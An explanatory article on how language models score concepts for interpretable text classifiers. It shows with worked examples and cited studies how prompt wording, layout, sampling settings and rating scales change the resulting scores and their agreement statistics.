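# How prompt wording, scoring format and sampling affect concept scores from language models

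## What is a concept score, and how does a language model produce one?

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first scores an input on a set of named concepts, then predicts a label from those scores alone. For a restaurant review, the concepts might be food quality, service and menu variety, and the label might be whether the reviewer liked the place. A concept score is the value the classifier assigns to one text for one concept. Because the prediction depends only on these scores, a person can explain it by looking at each score and its weight.

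In many recent text classifiers, a language model scores the concepts. A developer writes a question about each concept, sends it to the model along with the review, and converts the answer into a number. The scorer is the model together with its prompt and settings. The prediction layer is the simple formula, usually linear or logistic regression, that turns the scores into a prediction. Using a language model saves the developer from paying people to label thousands of texts, but it also makes every score depend on factors unrelated to the review, such as the phrasing of the question or the version of the model.

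### From x-rays to text

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), by Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, revived and named an older idea from face and animal recognition. The model has the form f(g(x)), where g turns the input x into a list of concept values and f turns those values into the prediction. One of the paper's systems graded arthritis in knee x-rays using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Another identified 200 species of bird from 112 attributes such as wing colour. Adding the bottleneck changed accuracy only slightly. The root-mean-square error on the x-rays was 0.418, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network, and the best version for birds misclassified 19.9% of photographs, compared with 17.5%.

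A radiologist could also overrule such a system. If it had mistaken an image artefact for a bone spur, she could change that one value and see the effect on the grade. Koh and colleagues distinguish task accuracy (whether the label is right) from concept accuracy (whether the concept values are right), and they would not expect edits to give meaningful results where concept accuracy is low.

Those networks learned their concepts from human labels. This is hard to repeat for text because, as *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) notes, useful concepts vary with the task and context and are hard to list beforehand. *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem with Text Bottleneck Models, in which GPT-4-0613 (OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4) proposes concepts from labelled examples in the dataset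 and then scores each text on each concept. Standard software then fits a regression that predicts the label from the scores, using linear regression if the label is a number, such as a star rating, and logistic regression if it is a category.

Accuracy depended heavily on the task. Across three sentiment classification datasets, the bottleneck averaged 89.6%, against 90.0% for a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on the same tasks. On fake news it reached 75.5%, against 95.0% for the fine-tuned model. The method was also expensive. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) criticises its need for several GPT-4 queries per text, which limited most of the experiments to 250 training and 250 test examples.

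Researchers still use this method, although GPT-4-0613 is long out of date. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to score texts on ten yes-or-no features and fitted a logistic regression to the answers.

### The concept record and the scoring call

Each concept in a Text Bottleneck Model is a short structured record. It holds a name, a description, a question, the possible responses, a response guide that defines when each response applies, and a mapping from responses to numbers. One record that Ludan and colleagues use as a model for the others concerns the build quality of a product. Its question is "What does the review say about the build quality of the product?", and the rest comes to this:

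| Response | When it applies | Score |
|---|---|---|
| High | The review describes the product as sturdy, durable or well made | +1 |
| Low | The review describes it as flimsy, badly designed or easy to break | −1 |
| Uncertain | The review is silent, vague or mixed on build quality | 0 |
| Not applicable | The review has nothing at all on build quality | 0 |

The last two responses overlap, since a review that doesn't mention the concept fits both, but this is harmless because both map to 0. A stranger mapping appears in a sample record for spotting scam emails, where an extremely generous offer scores +1, no offer scores −1 and an ordinary offer scores −2. A later clean-up prompt steers concepts towards scores of +1, 0 and −1, but the method doesn't require three points. A prompt in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 5 for how strongly a passage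 exhibits a concept.

To score a batch of reviews, the software sends GPT-4 the record (without the number mapping), the reviews and some instructions. GPT-4 must copy out snippets that support each possible response, weigh them in a few sentences, and then give its answer. Ordinary code looks up the answer in the mapping and stores the number.

Ludan and colleagues call this zero-shot scoring, meaning that the prompt contains no scored examples of the concept in question. It does contain a worked example for a different concept, build quality again, with four short product reviews. One review mentions sturdy packaging and some printing defects, and the example answer is "low" because the packaging is not the product. So even this kind of zero-shot prompt shows the model how much evidence is enough and how to score a mixed review.

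If GPT-4's output is not valid JSON (the data format specified in the prompt), or contains no answer that the mapping covers, the code records a 0. A 0 can mean that the review did not mention the concept, was mixed or vague about it, or that the software failed to parse the reply. The prediction layer treats all these cases the same way.

### How the model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, compare this to a logistic regression with a huge number of possible outcomes. The network first computes a raw score z for each token. The softmax function then turns the raw scores into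 probabilities that add up to 1:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, which the developer can often set. It controls how concentrated the probabilities are on the most likely token.

Suppose that GPT-4 is about to give its answer, and that only three tokens have any real chance: "high" with a raw score of 2, "low" with 1 and "uncertain" with 0. Changing the temperature changes their probabilities but not their order. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At 0.5 they become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and at 2 they flatten to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19.

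The software then chooses one token, either by sampling or by greedy decoding. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so at a temperature of 1 the example would yield "low" about one time in four. Two common settings, top-k and top-p, limit sampling to the most likely tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Setting the temperature to 0 normally selects greedy decoding, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero. The software adds the chosen token to the sequence and repeats the computation to get the next one.

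Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling but hides how close the probabilities were. The stored score is +1 whether "high" has a probability of 0.87 or only 0.40 against 0.38 for "low". In the close case, a tiny change in the raw scores is enough to turn +1 into −1. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) argues that, in text annotation generally, small changes of wording or layout alter the token sequence, which changes the probabilities and flips labels near a boundary.

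The written answer is a verbalized score. A developer who can see the probabilities may instead compute a token-probability score, for example by averaging the mapped values weighted by their probabilities. Here that gives 0.67 × 1 + 0.24 × (−1) + 0.09 × 0, or about 0.4. CHiLL, a classifier for clinical notes, builds its features from such probabilities. In a Text Bottleneck Model, GPT-4 writes the snippets and reasoning before the answer, so the probabilities at the answer depend on everything it has already written. If it had copied out a different snippet at the start, those probabilities might have been quite different.

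No step in this process checks the answer against the review. Fang and colleagues write that the model produces the most likely continuation, which may not be the correct label.

### From scores to a prediction

When Ludan and colleagues ran their system five times on restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable, most runs came up with concepts for food quality, service quality and menu variety. An invented classifier with just these three is enough to show the last step. Its prediction layer is a logistic regression that estimates the probability that a review is positive:

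logit = −0.5 + 1.2 × food quality + 0.8 × service + 0.6 × menu variety

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−logit))

For a review that praises the lamb and the long menu but never mentions the staff, the scorer returns +1 for food quality, 0 for service and +1 for menu variety. The logit is −0.5 + 1.2 + 0 + 0.6 = 1.3, which gives a probability of about 0.79.

The terms in the sum explain the prediction. Food quality added 1.2 to the logit, menu variety added 0.6, and service added nothing. A review with three zeros would have a logit of −0.5 and a probability of about 0.38, so the two positive scores account for the whole rise to 0.79. The weights are the same for every review, so a one-point change in food quality always moves the logit twice as far as a one-point change in menu variety.

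The drawback of this transparency is that scoring errors in a bottleneck reach the classifier, because the scores are its only data, whereas errors in an explanation added afterwards affect only the explanation. Butler and colleagues observe that an error in scoring a feature passes directly into the table from which the regression learns.

### The choices that fix a score

Camuffo and colleagues describe the input to an annotating model as one long string made up of the instructions, the context, the prompt, the text and the list of options. The developer supplies everything except the text and also decides what happens to the output, and two competent people can easily make different decisions at every step.

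| What the developer decides | One choice | Another choice |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the question | An open question about what the review contains (Ludan and colleagues) | A yes-or-no question (Butler and colleagues) |
| Definition of the concept | A description and a guide to each response (Ludan and colleagues) | A label and one sentence (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*) |
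| Rating scale | +1, 0, −1 (Ludan and colleagues) | 0 or 1 (Butler and colleagues) |
| Order of the options | "High" before "low" (Ludan and colleagues) | "Low" before "high" |
| Examples shown | Scored texts for an unrelated concept (Ludan and colleagues) | Scored texts for the same task (Fang and colleagues) |
| Grouping of requests | Several texts, one concept (Ludan and colleagues) | One text, all the features (Butler and colleagues) |
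| Read-out | The label that the model writes | The probabilities of the labels |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0 and a fixed random seed (Fang and colleagues) | Temperature 1 and repeated calls (Camuffo and colleagues) |
| Model version | GPT-4-0613 (Ludan and colleagues) | Claude Haiku 4.5 (Butler and colleagues) |

A new definition may change what the concept means, in which case the score should change too. But swapping the order of "high" and "low" in a list doesn't change the question, so if the score changes anyway, something is wrong with the measurement.

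### Stability, correctness and faithfulness

A score is stable if it stays the same when only irrelevant things change. It is correct if it matches what the text contains about the concept. Faithfulness applies to explanations, not scores. An explanation is faithful if it gives the real basis of the prediction.

Stability is the easiest of these to test because it needs no human labels. A developer can score the same review under two equivalent wordings and compare the results. If one score is +1 and the other is −1, at least one of them is wrong. However, a score can be perfectly stable and still be wrong every time.

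Ludan and colleagues tested correctness by having students on a graduate AI course answer the same concept questions as GPT-4. For the median concept on restaurant reviews, GPT-4's answers matched the students' exactly 89% of the time and had a correlation of 0.81 with them. On fake news, the figures were 55% and 0.32. Much of the disagreement on fake news came from concepts such as "Fact Checking", which GPT-4 scored without access to outside sources. Rerunning the same prompt could not have revealed this problem, because GPT-4 could return identical fake-news scores on every run and still agree with people only about half the time.

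Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, had GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 diagnose student errors in 100 excerpts from maths tutoring sessions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The models agreed with one another at 0.76 to 0.78, but with the human reference labels at only 0.52 to 0.60. All three tended to diagnose a gap in understanding when the evidence was thin. The human raters judged 21% of the excerpts impossible to diagnose, while each model did so for 9 or 10%. In one excerpt, the student's answer breaks off mid-calculation, and all three models still diagnosed a conceptual gap. Taking a majority vote among the models did not help, as its agreement with the human labels was 0.57.

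The human labels are also open to dispute, since the two raters agreed at only 0.59 before they discussed their differences. But random noise in the labels would not push three models in the same direction. The missing "not applicable" is the main concern for a concept bottleneck, because that response should produce a score of 0.

According to *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), language models generally respect explicit evidence in a text but tend to fill gaps with what they know about the person or organisation. For example, if the review of the lamb is about a restaurant famous for its waiters, a model might give it a service score of +1. Checking that score against facts about the restaurant would not reveal the error, but the score should be 0 because the review doesn't mention service.

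Faithfulness can fail even when every score is stable and correct. The arithmetic of the prediction layer is exact, so the contributions of 1.2 and 0.6 did produce the 0.79, but the name attached to a score may mislead. Ludan and colleagues judged that about 15% of their generated concepts leaked the label, meaning that the concept question was more or less the same as the classification task. In the five restaurant runs, the two most accurate models both contained such concepts, for example "Overall Restaurant Quality". A score of +1 on overall quality tells a user almost nothing about why a review was classified as positive.

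*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), a study of image classifiers, warns that small variations in scores with many possible values can carry extra information about the label. A prediction layer can use the difference between 0.62 and 0.64 on "wing colour" even if that difference has nothing to do with wings. Restricting scores to +1, 0 and −1 leaves much less room for this extra information, but it also discards any real difference between a good meal and a superb one.

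## How much does the wording of the question change the score?

A developer who wants to score menu variety might ask "What does the review say about the variety of the menu?" or "What does the reviewer say about the choice of dishes?" These are paraphrases, so a review should get the same score from both. The score should also stay the same if the developer keeps the question's wording and changes only the format, for example by putting the response options on separate lines or asking for the reply in JSON instead of plain text. But if the developer decides that a long wine list counts as menu variety, the definition of the concept has changed, and a review that praises the wine and complains about the short menu may deserve a different score.

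Prompt sensitivity is the change in a score when only the wording or layout of the question changes. This change is always unwanted, whereas a scorer should take a new definition into account. But it can be hard to tell a paraphrase from a new definition. A restaurant with forty kinds of pizza offers plenty of choice but not much variety, so the two questions above could reasonably get different answers for it.

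Most measurements of these effects come from social science text annotation and benchmark tests, not from concept bottleneck models. But annotation calls are very similar to a bottleneck's calls because both contain a text, a question and a fixed list of answers.

### Pairwise agreement and Krippendorff's alpha

The simplest way to compare two wordings is pairwise agreement, the share of texts that get the same label from both. If two wordings give the same label to nine reviews out of ten, pairwise agreement is 0.9. High agreement can be misleading when a concept is rare, because two wordings that almost always produce "no" will agree most of the time whatever the reviews contain.

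Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. Its formula is

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement to expect if someone shuffled the same labels at random among the texts. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Here are two invented sets of ten reviews, each scored under two wordings of the question "Does the review mention menu variety?":

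| Reviews | Both "yes" | Both "no" | Wordings differ | Pairwise agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept is common | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Concept is rare | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

In the first set, 11 of the 20 answers are "yes" and 9 are "no". Two answers drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 11 × 9 / (20 × 19), or 0.52. The observed rate of disagreement is 0.10, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.52 = 0.81. In the second set, only one of the 20 answers is "yes", so the two wordings never agreed that a review mentioned menu variety. Two answers drawn at random differ with probability 0.10, the same as the observed rate, so alpha is 0.

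The same thing happens with real labels. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), three doctoral students labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. On fiscal policy, their pairwise agreement was 0.88 and their alpha was 0.73. On commercial issues, which few of the texts discussed, their pairwise agreement was slightly higher at 0.90, but their alpha was 0.37.

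### New definitions compared with new wordings

To judge whether the choice of definition affects labels, a researcher needs to know how many labels would change from rewording alone. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) measures both effects. It uses 25 published definitions of six concepts that scholars define in competing ways, such as protest, terrorism and hate speech. Seven of the definitions were also paraphrased twice, keeping the rules the same. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5 labelled each text as "include", "exclude" or "indeterminate", the last for texts that lack the facts the definition requires.

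For two definitions d and d′, the disagreement rate is

δ(d, d′) = (1/n) Σᵤ 1[y(u, d) ≠ y(u, d′)]

Here y(u, d) is the label for text u under definition d, n is the number of texts labelled under both definitions, and the bracket is 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match. The result is 1 minus pairwise agreement. The definition sensitivity is the average over all pairs of competing definitions, and the paraphrase floor is the average over pairs of wordings of the same definition. Each cell below gives the definition sensitivity and then the paraphrase floor, as percentages of texts.

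| Concept | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 27B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5 / 5.6 | 44.1 / 8.7 | 47.1 / 12.0 |
| Assassination | 53.7 / 11.7 | 40.3 / 15.2 | 48.6 / 12.1 |
| Terrorism | 41.1 / 13.8 | 22.1 / 10.9 | 38.8 / 13.9 |
| Hate speech | 3.4 / 1.6 | 5.0 / 2.2 | 2.9 / 1.4 |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9 / 7.6 | 30.4 / 11.8 | 21.0 / 11.8 |
| Fake news | 17.2 / 9.7 | 14.3 / 4.9 | 61.0 / 22.2 |

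A new definition changed more labels than a paraphrase in all 18 cases, by a factor of 1.8 to 7.0. Much of this change is what a researcher would want. For example, one text described about a dozen people outside a high school asking a school board member to resign. When the definition of protest changed from requiring at least three participants to requiring at least 50, all three models switched from "include" to "exclude" and cited the minimum of 50.

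The paraphrase floors matter more for prompt sensitivity. Outside fake news they run from 1.4% to 15.2%, and for most of these concepts a harmless rewording changed the label of between one text in twenty and one in seven. The low figures for hate speech are weak evidence of stability, because no model labelled more than 3.3% of those texts "include" under any definition. That left little room for disagreement, as with the rare concept in the invented example. Mamaev and colleagues deliberately included borderline cases among the texts on protest and assassination, and reused the assassination texts for terrorism, which probably raised the rates for all three.

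In a comprehension check, each model read a definition with no text to label and answered questions about what its rule required. Gemma answered 131 of 138 questions correctly across the six concepts, and Qwen answered 135. Sonnet answered 48 of 50 correctly on protest and assassination. The models could read the rules, but they didn't always apply them. Two definitions of assassination differed only in that the stricter one required the attack to succeed, so any text that met the stricter definition must also meet the looser one. Yet of the texts that a model included under the stricter definition, it did not include between 4.5% and 9.6% under the looser one. These are clear scoring errors, and finding them required no human labels.

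When a definition changes in a known direction, the direction of the flips can also help show whether they result from the change or from random noise. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, stopped counting labour strikes in its 2024 definition. With this change, Gemma's label went from "include" to "exclude" for 264 texts and the other way for 10, whereas random noise would have produced a more even split.

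#### The repeat floor

Sonnet ran without temperature control, so some of its labels could change even when the prompt did not. Mamaev and colleagues reran some batches with identical prompts, and 8.2% of 182 labels changed. They called this share the repeat floor. For protest, the repeat floor was 5.0%, well below the paraphrase floor of 12.0%. For assassination, the two were nearly equal, at 12.2% and 12.1%. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that rewording the assassination definition changed more of Sonnet's labels than repeating the same prompt would have. A developer who tries each of two wordings only once could easily mistake repeat variation for an effect of the wording.

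Sonnet's results for fake news show a different problem, which is that it tended to give every claim in a batch the same label. It received the 600 single-sentence claims in twelve batches of 50, so the effective sample was twelve batches rather than 600 texts. Some of the definitions depend on facts about the news outlet, which the claims did not contain. With one wording of a definition, Sonnet labeled four batches "indeterminate" and eight "exclude", but with two paraphrases it labeled all twelve "exclude". Those four batches account for the entire paraphrase floor of 22.2%. When the researchers reran one of them with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed.

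Text Bottleneck Models also send several texts in one request, so they could have the same problem. With the build-quality record, a flip between "uncertain" and "not applicable" would not change the score, since both map to 0, but a flip from "uncertain" to "low" would change it from 0 to −1.

### Larger effects in older models

Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, varied only the wording of the prompts, using 20 for each task, half formal and half conversational, with the temperature at 0. In one task, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B had to identify what kind of answer a question calls for, such as a number, a person or a location. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6%, with a prompt that began "If someone asks the following question", to 80.8%, with one that began "Examine the meaning of the question". Llama's ranged from 39.2% to 75.6%.

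Liu calls the consistency of labels across equivalent prompts "inter-prompt reliability", and measures it by calculating the agreement between every pair of prompts, then taking the mean and standard deviation. For GPT-4o mini, the mean was about 0.71, so two people who wrote equivalent prompts for this task would typically have got different labels for nearly three in ten questions.

The other task was to rate the truth of 1,200 political statements on a six-point scale. Liu concludes that wording matters much less here because the model can draw on factual knowledge. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. For graded labels, Liu gives partial credit:

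agreement = 1 − |s − s′| / D

where s and s′ are the two scores and D is the largest possible distance between them. On a six-point scale with equal steps, neighbouring grades count as 80% agreement. By this measure the prompts agreed closely. But when Liu required exact matches, pairwise agreement ranged from only 0.46 to 0.71, which is no better than on the question task. What stayed low was the standard deviation, and that only means that all pairs of prompts disagreed to a similar extent. So a change of wording often altered the rating, though usually by a small step.

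For a bottleneck, the size of a score change matters as well as how often it happens. Under the same formula, scores of +1 and 0 on the three-point scale would count as 50% agreement. In the restaurant classifier, that difference in the food quality score changes the logit by 1.2.

One person wrote all of Liu's prompts, which probably makes them more alike than prompts by different researchers would be. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2026), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, had software write the paraphrases instead. Their method treats each prompt as if it were a human coder and computes Krippendorff's alpha across the coders. It produces two kinds of score:

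- The intra-prompt score compares repeated runs of the same prompt. Barrie and colleagues used 30 runs on up to 500 texts.
- The inter-prompt score compares different paraphrases. A separate model, PEGASUS, wrote ten for each of 25 temperature settings. At low temperatures the paraphrases stay close to the original, and at high ones they drift until some no longer make sense.

Paraphrases generated at low temperatures are the fair test, because a garbled prompt wouldn't be expected to work. Barrie and colleagues use 0.8 as a rough benchmark for good agreement, borrowed from research on human coders. GPT-3.5 gave repeatable results on most of their twelve tasks when the prompt stayed the same. But in seven of the twelve, the inter-prompt score quickly fell below 0.8 or varied widely while the paraphrases were still fairly close to the original. These seven included judging the tone of news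 articles and the stance of tweets about Donald Trump.

The prompts may be partly responsible. The news prompt instructs the model to label each article "as positive or negative", but a later output instruction adds a third code for neutral. The software paraphrased only the first instruction. Because the two instructions conflict, it is unclear when "neutral" applies, and a small rewording could easily change the model's label.

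The weakest task was predicting whether a person voted for Biden or Trump from a short profile that left out party and ideology. Its labels were unstable even under a fixed prompt. When Barrie and colleagues reran the four worst tasks with GPT-4o mini, the labels became more stable overall, but this task hardly improved. The profile doesn't contain enough information to determine the answer, and rewording the prompt can't add it. A scorer has much the same difficulty with a restaurant review that barely mentions the menu.

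### Which texts change their labels

If wording mostly affects borderline texts, the labels that change should belong to texts that people also find hard to label. Nakamura and colleagues tested this with 64 versions of the prompt for each of their 14 studies. The versions covered every combination of six optional components: a role for the model, a definition of the topic, classification rules, alternative names for the label, a description of the study and its data, and an instruction to reason step by step. Seven open-weight models labelled every text with every prompt.

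For each text, they computed the Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of the 64 prompts that yield "yes". This is the probability that two prompts picked at random (possibly the same one twice) give different labels. It is 0 if all the prompts agree and 0.5 if they split evenly.

In the seven studies where human agreement was higher, the average impurity for GPT-OSS 20B was 0.041 on texts that all three human coders labelled the same way and 0.165 on texts they disagreed on. This means that two prompts disagreed about 4% of the time on the easy texts and 17% on the hard ones. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 0.058 and 0.157. Six of the seven models showed a clear increase from easy to hard texts. The exception was Mistral 7B, the oldest model, with 0.186 on the easy texts and 0.173 on the hard ones. Its labels were unstable on both, which suggests that the cause was a weak model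 more than ambiguous texts.

Some of these 64 prompts contain a definition and rules and others contain neither, so the analysis mixes changes of wording with changes of definition. This makes the stability on easy texts more impressive, but a stable label does not prove that the model followed the definition. The model may have used its default meaning of the concept and produced the same label. Mamaev and colleagues suspect this of any annotation whose definition sensitivity is close to the paraphrase floor.

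Including the classification rules helped most, raising agreement with the human labels by about 3 percentage points. Alternative label names added 1.6 points, a role added 1.3, and the definition alone added only 0.6. In a separate test, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for the difficult task of deciding whether advice to American leaders during Cold War crises concerned an adversary's politics or its military. The new version had clearer definitions, explicit rules and guidance for mixed cases. Alpha among the three human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, though some of this gain may come from practice, since the same people labelled the same texts twice. Several recent models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the humans, but two of the smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

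People are sensitive to wording too. *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) gave the same altered instructions to human annotators and five open-weight models, for tasks such as rating how offensive a comment is. Both groups changed their answers when the instructions offered a different set of labels, which is arguably a change to the question itself. But typos in the instructions and reversing the order of the labels affected the models more than the people. Human disagreement can therefore justify some of a model's sensitivity to its prompt, but not a change of score caused by a typo.

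### Layout and output format

The best-known figures on prompt layout are from the Llama 2 era. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote a small grammar that generates equivalent layouts for a prompt. It varies the separators, spacing, capital letters and numbering of options without changing the words. For example, a prompt might have "Passage:" in one version and "PASSAGE" followed by a dash in another. They tested 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and measured the spread, which is the accuracy of the best layout minus that of the worst.

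With ten layouts per task, the median spread between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 percentage points. The largest was 76 points, for Llama 2 13B. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points across 320 layouts and a maximum of 56. Because the spread depends only on the two most extreme results, it tends to grow as researchers try more layouts, and it is a poor guide to the difference between two ordinary layouts. The best layouts for one model were often not the best for another, so a developer could not have avoided the problem by copying a layout that worked for another model.

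Later work found the same kind of effect in other models. According to *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), changing only the separator between worked examples can shift accuracy by 30 points. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions still do worse when a valid instruction uses unfamiliar phrasing. More capable models seem less sensitive. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a comparison of plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The format affected GPT-4 less but still made a difference, and no format was best in every case.

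There is less direct evidence on layout for the models of 2026, but the definition study includes an unplanned comparison. Mamaev and colleagues first ran Qwen 3.6 on four of the concepts with a grammar that forced its output into a fixed structure, then again with an older version of the software and a looser setting that only required valid JSON. The two runs differed on 1.05% of 20,754 labels, far fewer than a typical paraphrase changes. On the comprehension check, Qwen got 53 of 88 questions right with the grammar and 86 without it, mostly because the grammar cut off the longer answers. This truncation would not have affected a scorer that only has to return a single word, but it might affect one that must first copy out snippets and explain its reasoning, as in a Text Bottleneck Model.

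### Is prompt sensitivity an artefact?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from how researchers extract and mark answers. If a model writes a correct answer in an unexpected form, a rigid marking program counts it as wrong. Rewording the prompt may therefore change the form of the answers, and so the measured accuracy, without changing which answers the model would choose.

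One study tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model read the written answers and judged whether they matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The judge does not always have to be a language model, since a program that recognises equivalent expressions gave about equally stable results on a mathematics benchmark.

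The conventional method on the multiple-choice benchmarks compared the probabilities the model gave to the options, without reading a written answer. The contrast is therefore partly between two ways of reading out an answer, and token-probability scores may be more sensitive to the prompt than verbalized ones. Sclar and colleagues also relied mainly on probabilities, which may have inflated their figures. However, they found even larger spreads when they marked written answers by exact matching, a method suspected of the same problem.

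Other studies support part of the argument. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) found, across 140,000 answers from four models, that differences in accuracy between formats depended heavily on whether software could parse the answers. Barrie and colleagues removed malformed answers and recomputed their scores. Stability improved sharply on the task of sorting survey responses by political issue with arbitrary codes, such as 48 for coronavirus, so malformed answers had caused most of that task's instability. Stability hardly improved for the voter profiles with no party or ideology.

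Rigid marking and random sampling cannot account for most of the label changes that Mamaev and colleagues found when they paraphrased the prompts. They accepted only three labels and treated everything else as missing, so a correct answer in an unexpected form could not count as a change. Gemma and Qwen ran at a temperature of 0, and reruns on a second platform reproduced about 99% of their labels on the four concepts tested. Paraphrases still changed between 1.6% and 15.2% of the two models' labels.

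The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Hua and colleagues mostly report average accuracy, which can hold steady while individual answers change. If two wordings of a yes-or-no question are each right about 80 reviews out of 100 but have no errors in common, they disagree on 40. Human annotators in the same study checked whether each answer was right under all twelve templates, and for 27% of the questions the verdict changed at least once. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, it changed for 48%. Any two templates would disagree less often, because these figures count a question even if only one of the twelve verdicts differs. But a concept bottleneck explains its predictions one text at a time, so a wrong score for one review matters even when average accuracy is stable.

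The effect of wording also depends on the kind of question. Benchmark questions have correct answers, whereas the definition study deliberately selected borderline cases, where Nakamura and colleagues found that results differ most between prompts. A review that raves about every dish will probably get +1 for food quality under any sensible wording, but the score is much more likely to change with the wording if the reviewer loved the lamb and hated the fish.

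Score changes that come only from failures to read the model's replies still harm a concept bottleneck. In a benchmark, a researcher can mark the same answers again with a better program, and the model's measured accuracy recovers. A Text Bottleneck Model turns unreadable replies into zeros, so if a new prompt layout produces more of them, more reviews will seem not to mention the food.

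## How does the rating scale change the score?

A developer who wants finer detail than "high", "low" and "uncertain" might ask for menu variety on a scale from 1 to 5, or from 0 to 10. If the choice of scale were like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, a simple formula would turn one set of scores into the other. To find out, researchers first rescale all the scores to run from 0 to 1. A raw score r on a scale from a to b becomes

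z = (r − a) / (b − a)

so a 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes (4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.75. Scale sensitivity is the change in z when the rating scale changes and everything else stays the same.

### Sixteen scales for the same texts

Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had language models score the same texts on 16 scales. The scales differ in format, range and sign. A continuous scale allows decimals, while an ordinal scale allows only whole numbers. The range is the number of whole-number points. A signed scale is centred on 0, and an unsigned scale has no negative numbers. Each scale below came in a continuous and an ordinal version:

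| Points | Signed | Unsigned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 to +1 | 1 to 3 |
| 5 | −2 to +2 | 1 to 5 |
| 11 | −5 to +5 | 0 to 10 |
| 21 | −10 to +10 | 0 to 20 |

Five models (GPT 5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8 27B and GLM 5.3 Flash) scored the political leaning of 1,700 sentences from American news, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments. Each model was run with both a plain zero-shot prompt and a longer one with a rubric. The tasks are again text annotation, though scoring a film review for sentiment is very close to scoring a restaurant review for food quality.

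Jo and colleagues compared only minimal pairs, meaning two scales that differ in one respect. There are 40 of these: 8 that differ in format, 8 in sign and 24 in range. For each pair of scales s and t, they calculated two averages over the N texts:

numerical sensitivity = (1/N) Σᵢ |zᵢₛ − zᵢₜ|

semantic sensitivity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[g(zᵢₛ) ≠ g(zᵢₜ)]

Numerical sensitivity is how much the average score changes. Semantic sensitivity is the share of texts that change category. Here, g sorts each rescaled score into one of three categories, the most that a 3-point scale can express: "low" (below 1/3), "middle" or "high" (above 2/3).

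A large move can leave the category alone, and a small one can change it. Suppose that two reviews both get 7 for menu variety on a scale from 0 to 10, and that the model then scores them again from 0 to 20:

| Review | Score out of 10 | Rescaled | Score out of 20 | Rescaled | Shift | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0.70 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.20 | Stays high |
| B | 7 | 0.70 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.05 | High to middle |

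Review A's score moved four times as far as review B's, but only B changed category. For these two reviews, the numerical sensitivity is 0.125 and the semantic sensitivity is 50%.

The actual averages over all tasks, prompts and models were:

| What changed | Numerical sensitivity | Semantic sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Range | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Sign | 0.085 | 20.3% |

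A change that should make no difference moved scores by about a tenth of the scale and put about one text in five into a different category.

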